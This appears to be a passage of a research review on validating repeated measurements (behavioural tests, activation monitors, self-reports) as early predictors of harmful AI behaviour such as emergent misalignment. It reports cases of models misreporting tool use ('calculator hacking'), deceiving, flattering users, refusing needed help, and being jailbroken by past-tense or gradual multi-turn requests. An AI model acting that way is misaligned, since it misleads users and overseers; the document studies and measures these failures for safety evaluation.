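# Validating repeated measurements of AI systems as early predictors of later harmful behaviour

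## What a repeated measurement is asked to predict

Developers train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and software agents, in many small steps, then train them further for particular uses, connect them to tools and replace them with new versions. Somebody can test the system at every stage and repeat the test later. Most testing describes the system as it is on the day, but a series of results can also be used to forecast harmful behaviour that has not happened yet. To validate such a forecast, researchers take systems whose later behaviour they have on record and check how often, and how far ahead, the earlier results would have predicted it.

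The quantity that an evaluator measures again and again is the signal: a test score, say, or a reading of the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. The outcome is the later harmful behaviour, together with a stated rule for deciding whether it occurred, and the onset is the moment at which it first occurs. The evaluator makes the prediction at a fixed moment, the landmark time, from what anyone could have known by then. The look-back window is the stretch of past measurements that go into the prediction. The forecast horizon is the stretch of future time that the prediction covers. An evaluator at step 50 of a training run might use the five latest results and ask about the next 30 steps. Write s for the landmark time, w for the length of the look-back window, h for the horizon and T for the onset. The quantity to estimate is then

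P( s < T ≤ s + h | signal values from s − w to s, and T > s )

The condition T > s restricts the question to systems in which the harm has not yet begun at time s. If the signal, or the risk estimated from it, crosses an alarm threshold at time A, the lead time is T − A, which is positive for an early alarm and negative for a late one.

### Agent steps, releases and training runs

The shortest timescale is within a single task performed by an agent, a language model that works through a chain of actions. The unit observed is one run of the task, time is counted in steps, and a typical outcome is the first openly unethical act. *PreAct-Bench* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 such runs in ethical and unethical pairs. Monitors see only the steps before the open act and have to judge how the run will end. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, revises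 the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with faculty members. Each step is defensible, but together they look like preparation for favouring candidates tied to particular staff.

Human readers reached an average F1 of 0.907 on this task (F1 runs from 0 to 1, rising as more unethical runs are caught and falling with false accusations). The language model Gemma3-27B reached 0.839, and the Qwen3Guard family of purpose-built safety filters scored between 0.175 and 0.261. Half of the runs are unethical, so a monitor that flags every run as unethical gets 0.667, which is exactly what the smallest ordinary language model in the comparison scored in all five domains. The human average is somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped annotators who scored below 0.3. A language model wrote the unethical runs around a hidden objective that was there from the start, so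 the task tests whether a monitor can recognise a plan already in motion, not whether it can forecast that a well-behaved agent will go wrong.

In deployment, time is measured by the calendar. The unit is a released model or a week of its traffic, and the outcome is usually a rate, such as the number of conversations in 100,000 that contain a given misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of tools. They estimated each rate by having the new model write the next reply in real conversations from an earlier deployment, and then applied the same graders to the new model's real traffic. They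 fixed the GPT-5.4 estimates before looking at the real rates, but the estimates include a change they made to their method after the model's release. One category, "calculator hacking", first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

A rate can show when harm began only after someone sets the level at which it counts as harm. It also matters whether time is counted in weeks or releases. Across the categories, the median variation within one release was larger than the median change from one release to the next, but in the categories that moved most, the change between releases was larger. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during deployment, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

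During training, the unit is a run and time is measured in training steps. The evaluator measures checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on narrow sets of examples, most of them harmful, and took a measurement every ten steps, thirteen per run. At each checkpoint they recorded the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts and computed how far the average had moved from its starting point along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Those seven numbers are the signal, and the outcome they are meant to predict is emergent misalignment, as in many other prediction experiments.

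### Emergent misalignment as an outcome

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a finished model is trained further, or fine-tuned, on narrow harmful material. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with insecure programs. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and found the same effect after training on wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank as its first idea.

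This outcome is convenient for studying prediction because researchers can provoke it on purpose and put the same questions to every checkpoint. How often it appears depends heavily on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original 20 per cent rate came from eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions fixed in advance. They found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it on both random seeds (repeats of the same training with different chance elements). Both of those models had more than 200 billion parameters.

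Nghiem and colleagues' smaller models did become misaligned. The training material probably explains part of this apparent contradiction. Their dangerous test runs used risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, whereas a run that trained the Llama model on insecure code reached only 4 per cent. Training on advice can produce high rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material.

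The studies also use different rules for the outcome, which changes when the onset occurs. Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous once more than 6 per cent of its usable answers fall below a fixed alignment score. Schreiber and Goldstein train a twin model on secure code and look for a statistically significant gap between the twins, because any fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour slightly worse. Their rule isolates the effect of the insecure code, but it makes the onset depend on how many answers they collect, because a smaller gap becomes significant with more answers. Under this rule, two 40-step runs of Qwen3-235B with the same data and recipe but different seeds had their last safe checkpoints at steps 24 and 12. A forecast based on the recipe alone would have missed that difference, which is a good part of the case for measuring the run itself.

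### Classifying, detecting and warning

A monitor can give a verdict on a finished case, raise an alarm while the harm is under way, or raise one before it begins. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, insist on keeping these jobs apart, since only a warning leaves time to prevent all of the failure. Their experiments concern an ordinary failure, repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of room. On two of three models the median first alarm from their monitors came 137 to 232 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) before the loop. On the third, Mistral, it came 44 to 108 tokens after the loop had started, though the monitors caught 99 per cent of the loops. They are good detectors there and poor at warning. (The study subtracts the onset from the alarm time, so its early alarms carry a minus sign.)

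The same distinction applies to emergent misalignment. The monitor of Nghiem and colleagues uses the seven numbers at a checkpoint to estimate the misaligned-answer rate at that same checkpoint. Its look-back window is a single measurement, apart from the starting point, and its forecast horizon is zero. It detected dangerous checkpoints very well, flagging 213 of 217 and wrongly flagging only 5 of 251 safe ones. But the 217 dangerous checkpoints came from only 24 runs, about nine of the thirteen checkpoints in each, so most of the correct flags came at or after the onset. The alarm came before the onset in four runs, at the onset in 16 and after it in four, with a mean lead time of 0.4 training steps. All five wrongly flagged checkpoints belonged to runs that later became dangerous, so a warning system would count them as successes, although they are errors for a detector. The researchers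 recommend the monitor mainly as a lightweight screen for deciding when to run the more resource-intensive behavioural test.

"Early" can also mean at a lower share of bad training data, rather than sooner in time. Wang and colleagues found that a pattern in GPT-4o's activations, which they named the "toxic persona", rose when as little as 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while their misalignment test still returned zero. They compared separately trained models, each with a different share of bad data. The result is good evidence that the activations are more sensitive than the test, but it does not establish that they change first within any one training run.

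### Measuring accuracy

Suppose an evaluator follows 200 training runs, all harmless at step 50, and estimates each run's risk of turning harmful before training ends.

| Forecast risk at step 50 | Runs | Later harmful | Never harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 6 | 114 | 5% |
| 30% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| All runs | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |

If the evaluator raises an alarm only for the 80 per cent group, it flags 24 of the 40 harmful runs, a detection rate of 60 per cent, and 6 of the 160 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of just under 4 per cent. Extending the alarm to the 30 per cent group raises the detection rate to 85 per cent (34 of 40) but also raises the false-alarm rate to 29 per cent (46 of 160), so the two rates need to be read together.

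AUROC summarizes the ranking across all possible thresholds. Pairing each of the 40 harmful runs with each of the 160 harmless runs gives 6,400 pairs. The harmful run had the higher forecast in 4,836 of them, and the two were tied in 1,228. With each tie counted as half, AUROC is (4,836 + 614) / 6,400, or about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Forecasts are calibrated when the share of runs that turn harmful matches the forecast probability. The forecasts of 5 and 80 per cent were calibrated, but only 20 per cent of the runs with a forecast of 30 per cent turned harmful. Halving every forecast would have left the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but made the calibration much worse. Nghiem and colleagues found a similar problem with their monitor, which they built on runs that trained a small add-on to the network. When they applied it to runs that retrained the whole network, AUROC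 stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold the monitor missed about 22 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, up from 2 per cent.

The invented harm is also far more common than most harm in deployment. Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. In 100,000 such conversations, the alarm in the table, which detects 60 per cent of cases and has a false-alarm rate of about 4 per cent, would catch about 21 cases and raise some 3,750 false alarms. An alarm whose false-alarm rate is tolerable for a few hundred training runs can therefore be useless for live traffic.

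None of these measures, including AUROC, accounts for when the alarm came. In a 2024 evaluation that De Negri and colleagues cite, the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than chance, for those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment. This suggests that its predictions partly reflected doctors' own suspicions.

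### Why prediction cannot be assumed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. The report concludes that we cannot safely assume that a well-made safety test predicts later behaviour even roughly.

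Many tests do not measure the ability they were designed to measure. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut, in which case its score overstates what it can do. Even an accurate score may not predict how a model will behave in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail. In another study, rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further difficulty.

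Repeating a test does not fix any of this, because it can only show change in what the test measures. An evaluator who had run those benchmarks before and after the warmth training would probably have seen almost no change, and would have taken that as reassurance.

The finding, worded as "not reliably", also does not rule out that particular signals predict particular outcomes, and much of the evidence behind it concerns general benchmarks. The review covers work published before December 2025, which predates the deployment forecasts of Williams and colleagues and the checkpoint experiments of Nghiem and colleagues. Anyone who proposes a signal therefore has to show that it predicts the specific outcome, based on later behaviour that was not used to choose the signal.

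## Telling a real change from measurement noise

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model gets a slightly different score each time it takes the same test. If a signal moves as much on an unchanged system as it does between safe and dangerous ones, it cannot predict much. Measurement theory makes this exact. Call the share of the variation between systems that is real, and not noise, the signal's reliability, r. Provided that the noise has nothing to do with the outcome,

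correlation of measured signal with outcome = √r × correlation of true value with outcome

If the true value correlates with later harm at 0.8 but half of the variance in the measured scores is noise, the measured scores correlate with later harm at only 0.57, and changing the alarm threshold cannot recover the difference. Changes are harder to measure than levels. When an evaluator subtracts one checkpoint's score from another's, the result contains the noise from both, but most of the true value cancels because the two checkpoints share it. A test can therefore rank different models well but still be poor at detecting whether one of them has changed.

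### A rise from 3 to 5 per cent

Suppose a checkpoint gives 15 harmful answers out of 500 (3 per cent) and the next one gives 25 out of 500 (5 per cent). The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves the difference, is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 500 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) = 0.0124

or 1.24 percentage points. The rise of 2 points is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. An unchanged model would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. It would be just as wrong to conclude that nothing had happened, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4. If the rate really had gone from 3 to 5 per cent, a test of this size would reach significance only a little more than a third of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent takes about 1,500 answers from each checkpoint.

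Detecting a change in a rarer harm takes far more answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that telling a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Many published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are about this low.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent of one another and that the two sets of answers are unrelated. Both assumptions are usually wrong. One leads to underestimating the noise, and the other to overestimating it.

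### Questions, paraphrases and judges

At Meta, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (a different Wang from the one who led the OpenAI study), splits the noise in a score into two parts:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the sampling of answers

An evaluator can reduce the noise from sampling answers by asking each question many times. The noise from the choice of questions remains, because another equally good set would still have given a different score. Testing a series of checkpoints on the same questions never reveals this second kind of noise, since the fluctuations between checkpoints reflect only the sampling of answers. The rate of harmful answers could therefore rise smoothly on the test questions and hardly at all on similar ones.

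Asking both checkpoints the same questions has a large advantage because the evaluator can compare the answers question by question. Suppose that, of the same 500 questions, 12 drew a harmful answer at both checkpoints, 3 only at the first, and 13 only at the second. Only the last two groups, 16 questions in total, show a change. The difference of 10 between them is 2.5 standard errors (10 / √16), compared with 1.6 when the answers are not paired.

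Pairing helps only to the extent that both checkpoints tend to fail the same questions, and random variation in their answers limits this overlap. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50 per cent must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance without pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining it with averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. In another example, two training runs tested on 500 software tasks differed by 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone, and by 3.5 once each task's result was averaged over five successive checkpoints. Both examples measure programming ability, but the same arithmetic applies to measures of harm. Averaging over five checkpoints can delay an early warning, because a sudden change appears at only a fifth of its size in the first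 average that includes it.

Evaluators also reword each question several times to collect more data. Six paraphrases provide less information than six separate questions, because a model that goes wrong on one wording will often go wrong on the others. If the answers to m paraphrases correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is three, which would reduce the 1.6 standard errors in the example to 0.9. Kaplan measured factors of up to three in real comparisons.

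The remedy is to resample whole questions. The evaluator randomly draws as many questions as the test contains, allowing repeats, keeps all the paraphrases of each question together, and recomputes the difference. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results gives the confidence interval. Resampling individual paraphrases would make this interval too narrow. Similarly, Kaplan points out that the original 20 per cent rate for GPT-4o comes from eight questions, so the sample size is eight however many answers are collected.

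Another language model usually grades the answers. Its random errors tend to be small. When Kaplan had a classifier grade the same 600 replies twice, 98.5 per cent of the labels matched. Only comparison with human labels can reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of harmful examples placed in a model's prompt, reports such a check on 320 answers. The judge caught 85.1 per cent of the answers that people considered misaligned and correctly passed 98.9 per cent of the rest. With those error rates, a true rise from 3 to 5 per cent would appear as one from 3.6 to 5.3 per cent. The measured change is about a sixth too small because subtracting one rate from the other nearly cancels the false positives but not the missed cases.

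An evaluator who switches judges partway through a series could mistake the difference between the judges for a change in the model. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judges score the same 100 answers from 0 to 10, and the average was 4.37 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.23 with GPT-4.1-mini. That difference of 1.14 points is larger than the gap between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code under either judge (1.04 and 0.54).

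### Testing the test on known changes

A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight. Kaplan checked behavioural tests in the same way on two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly. The main test has 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases, covering whether a model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. Another 30 questions cover whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests come from an existing benchmark. The score is the percentage of replies that a separate language model classifies as aligned.

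In the null test, 40 versions of the models answered every self-interest question twice, so the true difference between each version's two sets of answers was zero. The measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points in either direction, and averaged 0.6 across the versions. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A null test cannot show that the instrument would detect a real change, because a judge that approved every answer would also pass.

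To check that, Kaplan fine-tuned versions of the models on sets of 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Kaplan used the version trained only on correct advice as the baseline, rather than the original models, because that training alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

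Kaplan also split the variability in six of the self-interest comparisons by source. Grading the same replies twice showed that the classifier accounted for 2 to 16 per cent. The null test showed that the models' own randomness accounted for 73 to 96 per cent. The rest reflected real differences between versions that varied from question to question. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would. That is right for random noise, but regrading cannot measure a consistent bias, and the classifier for medical answers recognised only 77 per cent of the known harmful ones.

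The smallest shift the instrument would detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen with reasoning on, this was about 3 percentage points on self-interest. For Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, it was roughly 6.5 to 11 points, and 11 to 23 points on the harmful requests, which had no paraphrases. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

When a comparison detected no change, Kaplan reported an equivalence bound to show how large a shift it could have missed. The bound is the smallest margin either side of zero that contains the whole 90 per cent confidence interval. In one comparison the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, giving a bound of 2.9. In another it ran from −9.2 to +0.3, giving a bound of 9.2. Neither change would be significant in an ordinary test, but the second interval leaves room for a fall of 9 points. Kaplan calculated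 the bounds after the experiments, whereas anyone using them to clear a model for release would have to set the acceptable range beforehand.

### A shift that reasoning hid

The doses had very different effects depending on whether Qwen reasoned before answering. The table gives the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

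| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan could not detect a shift until 90 per cent of the training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same models became steadily less aligned as the harmful share grew. On medical questions held back from training, the model trained on 75 per cent harmful data gave harmful answers 2 per cent of the time with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off. Measurements of the model's activations also changed with the harmful share.

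Allowing the model 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, cutting the fall at 75 per cent from 21 points to 5. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, and fewer than 2 per cent of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests either that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again, but the experiments do not show which is correct.

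The setting that could detect the smallest shifts therefore missed this one. Qwen with reasoning on gives the aligned answer about 95 per cent of the time. Answers that uniform contain little noise, but leave little room for differences between versions to show. This ceiling explains only part of the result, since 30 points is far more than it could hide. A test with a small minimum detectable shift can still miss the change that matters. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on while the harmful share gradually rose would have seen no change and then a sudden drop.

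The shift was probably less completely hidden than the table suggests. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that reached the length limit and asked again. When the reasoning was instead cut off at 4,096 tokens, the 75 per cent version fell by about 4 points. The unmodified model's scores also differed by up to 3 points between servers, and the versions tested with reasoning on ran on different servers from their reference. The 2.9-point bound for the 75 per cent version with reasoning on does not include this variation between servers. The size of the hidden shift is also uncertain, because with no reasoning the 75 per cent version fell by 30 points in one experiment and by 21 and 23 in two others.

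The evidence comes from two small open models (8 to 9 billion parameters), and Kaplan induced the shifts deliberately. Most doses had only one training run. Kaplan did not test updates by a provider or a model that conceals a change on purpose. The questions were also easy to recognise as a test, with two AI judges rating them 6 out of 7 on average for recognisability. As in OpenAI's work on the "toxic persona", the doses are separately trained models, so they don't show how far in advance a measurement could predict harmful behaviour.

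### Measuring the outcome

Errors in measuring the outcome distort a validation even when the early signal is sound. In the invented example of 200 training runs, suppose the final test had missed 6 of the 40 harmful runs, and 4 of those 6 had raised an alarm. The evaluator would count those four correct alarms as false, and the false-alarm rate would rise from under 4 per cent to 6 per cent. If the same judge grades both the early and final tests, errors can instead make the forecast look better than it is, because the judge misses the same kinds of harmful behaviour in both.

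The measured rate of emergent misalignment can depend heavily on the choice of judge and cut-off. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded identical answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the cut-off, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. The 6 per cent line that Nghiem and colleagues use to define a dangerous checkpoint falls inside that range, so changing the judge could in principle shift the measured onset, or remove it, without any change in the model. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which were odd but harmless, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned.

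The direction of a measured change is much less sensitive to the grading cut-off than the measured level is. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a check on 509,453 graded answers that moved the cut-off from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale. At every setting, more than 96 per cent of 75 before-and-after comparisons agreed in direction. This is a reason to define the outcome as a change from a matched harmless fine-tune, graded by the same judge, rather than as crossing a fixed rate.

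Even a well-measured overall rate leaves out which behaviours have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that measures eight separately, among them deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and abusive content. It has 3,202 test items, and for each fine-tuned model the researchers removed the items on subjects that its training data covered. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, which gave 104 combinations, and for each behaviour calculated

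shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change and a shift of 1 means the worst possible rate. The formula magnifies changes in behaviours that were already common. For the model Gemma-4-31B, a shift of 0.43 in deception is a rise of only 12 percentage points, because the rate started at 70 per cent.

Domingues and colleagues then put the eight original questions to the same fine-tuned models. Averaged over the eight models, the misalignment rate on those questions was zero after training on insecure code, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. The rate was also zero after training on wrong mathematics, although deception had shifted by 0.31. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

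Averaging over a broader set of questions does not solve this. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.08 across all eight behaviours, and most of that came from deception. Opposite movements can also offset each other. In the control models, which trained on harmless answers, deception fell by 0.11 while hallucination (making up facts) rose by 0.03, and the overall average was −0.02. Kaplan had the same problem in a preliminary run, where a combined score over seven dispositions fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while self-interest alone fell by about 18.

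A single rate still indicates how much a model has changed overall. The rate on the eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, and one pattern common to all eight behaviours accounted for 77.5 per cent of the variation between models trained on the same data. The order of the models was also stable. When Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of cut-offs for misalignment and coherence, at most two neighbouring models changed places, and their two judges ranked the eight models identically. But these comparisons average over thousands of items and 13 datasets, whereas an onset depends on when a single run crosses a threshold. No training run was repeated, so the reported intervals don't include variation between training runs.

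Some of the measured shift may reflect lost ability. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift, 0.57, but it also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and its share of coherent answers fell by 23 points. A model that has become worse at recalling facts will give more wrong answers on a hallucination test without becoming less honest. Domingues and colleagues found only weak correlations between lost ability and the shifts across all their models, so lost ability cannot explain most of the effect, but Ministral's losses make its result hard to interpret.

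The eight-question rate tracks deception worse than any other behaviour, and deception is also one of the hardest to grade. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two judges agreed with a human annotator at about 0.6 on average over the eight behaviours, but only at 0.44 and 0.36 on deception. Those figures come from roughly 22 answers per behaviour, all labelled by one person. The judges agreed with each other at 0.80 on the full set of answers, which contains fewer hard cases, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Forecasting deception first requires more human labels for it.

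## Selecting the tests worth repeating

Measuring an outcome well takes hundreds or thousands of graded answers, which is a lot to collect at every checkpoint. Evaluators therefore look for a signal that takes fewer resources to measure, so they can repeat it often and save the full test for measuring the final outcome. The candidate signals differ in the access they need, the resources each reading takes and how close they are to the harm.

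| Signal | Access needed | Cost of one reading | Closeness to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Sending prompts to the model | Generating and grading answers | Samples the behaviour itself, under test conditions |
| Self-report questionnaire | Sending prompts to the model | Short answers on a fixed scale, no judge | Describes the behaviour |
| Internal activations | The model's weights | One pass over a set of prompts, after an expensive set-up | Indirect, through a link learned from earlier runs |
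| Training statistics, such as loss (the model's error on its training examples) | The developer's training records | Almost nothing | Tracks progress on the examples, harmful or not |

An outside evaluator can usually use only the first two. Williams and colleagues generated replies to real user conversations before release, which is also a behavioural test, but few people outside a developer could run one like it.

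A signal is worth repeating if it improves predictions on runs the evaluator has not yet seen, compared with signals that are easier to collect. Those easier signals should include the training loss and the number of steps trained, which require no extra testing. Harmful fine-tuning tends to do more damage the longer it continues, so the step count alone may predict quite well. Closeness to the harm is not enough to decide which signals to repeat, since the "toxic persona" activations at OpenAI rose while the misalignment test still returned zero.

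### Single prompts and whole conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives advice based on the company's experience of testing its own Claude models. Anthropic points out that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, this means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

Many of those tests grade a single reply to a single prompt. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's objection that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a good reply to the first message is a poor guide to the reply to the fifth. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user seeks help with a romance scam a little at a time, under the pretext of helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless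 on its own, and the scam is apparent only when the conversation is read as a whole.

Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, and failing the whole conversation if any reply in it is inappropriate. Anyone who repeats such a test has to keep the conversations the same length. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of giving an inappropriate reply each time, it will fail about 10 per cent of five-reply conversations and about 18 per cent of ten-reply ones. The simulated user also reacts to what the model writes, so two checkpoints never face quite the same conversation, and comparing them is less precise than if both had answered identical questions.

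Refusal rates can also mislead. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score well while failing people who need help, and a rising refusal rate across checkpoints would look like growing safety. Anthropic therefore recommends counting refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones. It also recommends using new questions, because a model may have been trained on the old ones. However, comparing checkpoints requires identical questions. A reasonable compromise is to compare all checkpoints on a fixed, private set and, as a check, add new questions at some of them.

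Some evidence suggests that the format changes the results. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 proprietary models with single prompts and with conversations that adapted to the replies. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2 to 65 per cent of the time and conversations 8 to 88 per cent. The two tests also ranked the models differently. This shows only that single prompts miss weaknesses a model already has. Neither Cisco's comparison nor Anthropic's advice tests whether a series of conversation scores predicts later harm better than a series of single-prompt scores.

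### When self-reports predict behaviour

A questionnaire takes much less compute than a simulated conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models' answers about themselves matched their behaviour in four tasks covering risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy under social pressure, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

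The study compared two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, broad personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The other followed the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that intentions towards a specific act predict that act. It asked, for example, whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The study tested each model under 54 combinations of sampling settings, system prompts and questionnaire versions. The correlations below are between the second questionnaire and the behaviour, calculated within each model and then averaged across models.

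| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores had no predictive value in either setting. Within the same conversation, only 3 of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

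The right-hand column is the relevant one for forecasting, because real conversations don't start with a questionnaire. The correlation for sycophancy disappeared there. The models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly stable between the two settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour did not (−0.02). The questionnaire had apparently been influencing the behaviour it seemed to predict. With all four tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations, while Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent but did not restore the link with behaviour in any model, and it weakened the link for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38.

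In the implicit bias results, a model gave more stereotyped responses under the settings in which it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, and this held across separate conversations. An evaluator who took the reported intentions at face value would therefore predict the opposite of the model's behaviour. A stable inverse relationship can still support a prediction if the evaluator fixes its direction in advance.

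Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model with itself under different settings but did not follow any model through training, so it remains unknown whether self-reports change before behaviour does. Honesty questionnaires are easy enough to run that they are worth trying in a study that does follow models through training. There is little reason to expect sycophancy questionnaires to work.

### Choosing on some runs and scoring on others

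Activations offer far more candidates than questionnaires do, since a single layer of a model can produce thousands of numbers, and some will appear to predict harm by luck. Suppose an evaluator has 36 training runs, 24 of which turn harmful, and tries 20 signals that are unrelated to one another and don't predict harm. Each has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but with this few runs the measured value typically differs from that by about 0.10. The best of the 20 will average about 0.69 on these runs and 0.5 on new ones.

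The evaluator therefore has to use one set of runs to choose the signal, the layer, the formula that turns readings into a risk, and the alarm threshold. The evaluator should compute the final score only after making all these choices, on runs that played no part in them. An evaluator who adjusts the threshold after seeing that score needs another set of unseen runs.

Counting checkpoints as separate runs makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Measuring 36 runs 13 times each gives 468 checkpoints, but a run's model at step 60 is nearly the same as at step 50, trained on the same data with the same seed. The inflation formula for paraphrases also applies here. If the errors on a run's 13 checkpoints correlate at 0.5, the variance is 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 7 times what it would be for independent checkpoints, so the 468 checkpoints carry about as much information as 67 independent ones.

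Dividing the checkpoints at random is even worse. If step 50 of a run is in the fitting set and step 60 of the same run is in the test set, a flexible formula can score well just by identifying the run. All of a run's checkpoints must therefore be on the same side of the split.

The claim being tested determines how much more to hold out. Holding out runs is enough to show that a signal works on another run of a familiar recipe. Claims about new training data require holding out whole datasets, and claims about new models require holding out whole models. The sample size is then the number of datasets or models, not the number of runs, so 36 runs on three datasets provide only three examples of a new dataset.

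### Seven directions in a model's activations

The trait-space study by Nghiem and colleagues follows most of this procedure and compares many signals on the same runs. Its seven directions represent honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

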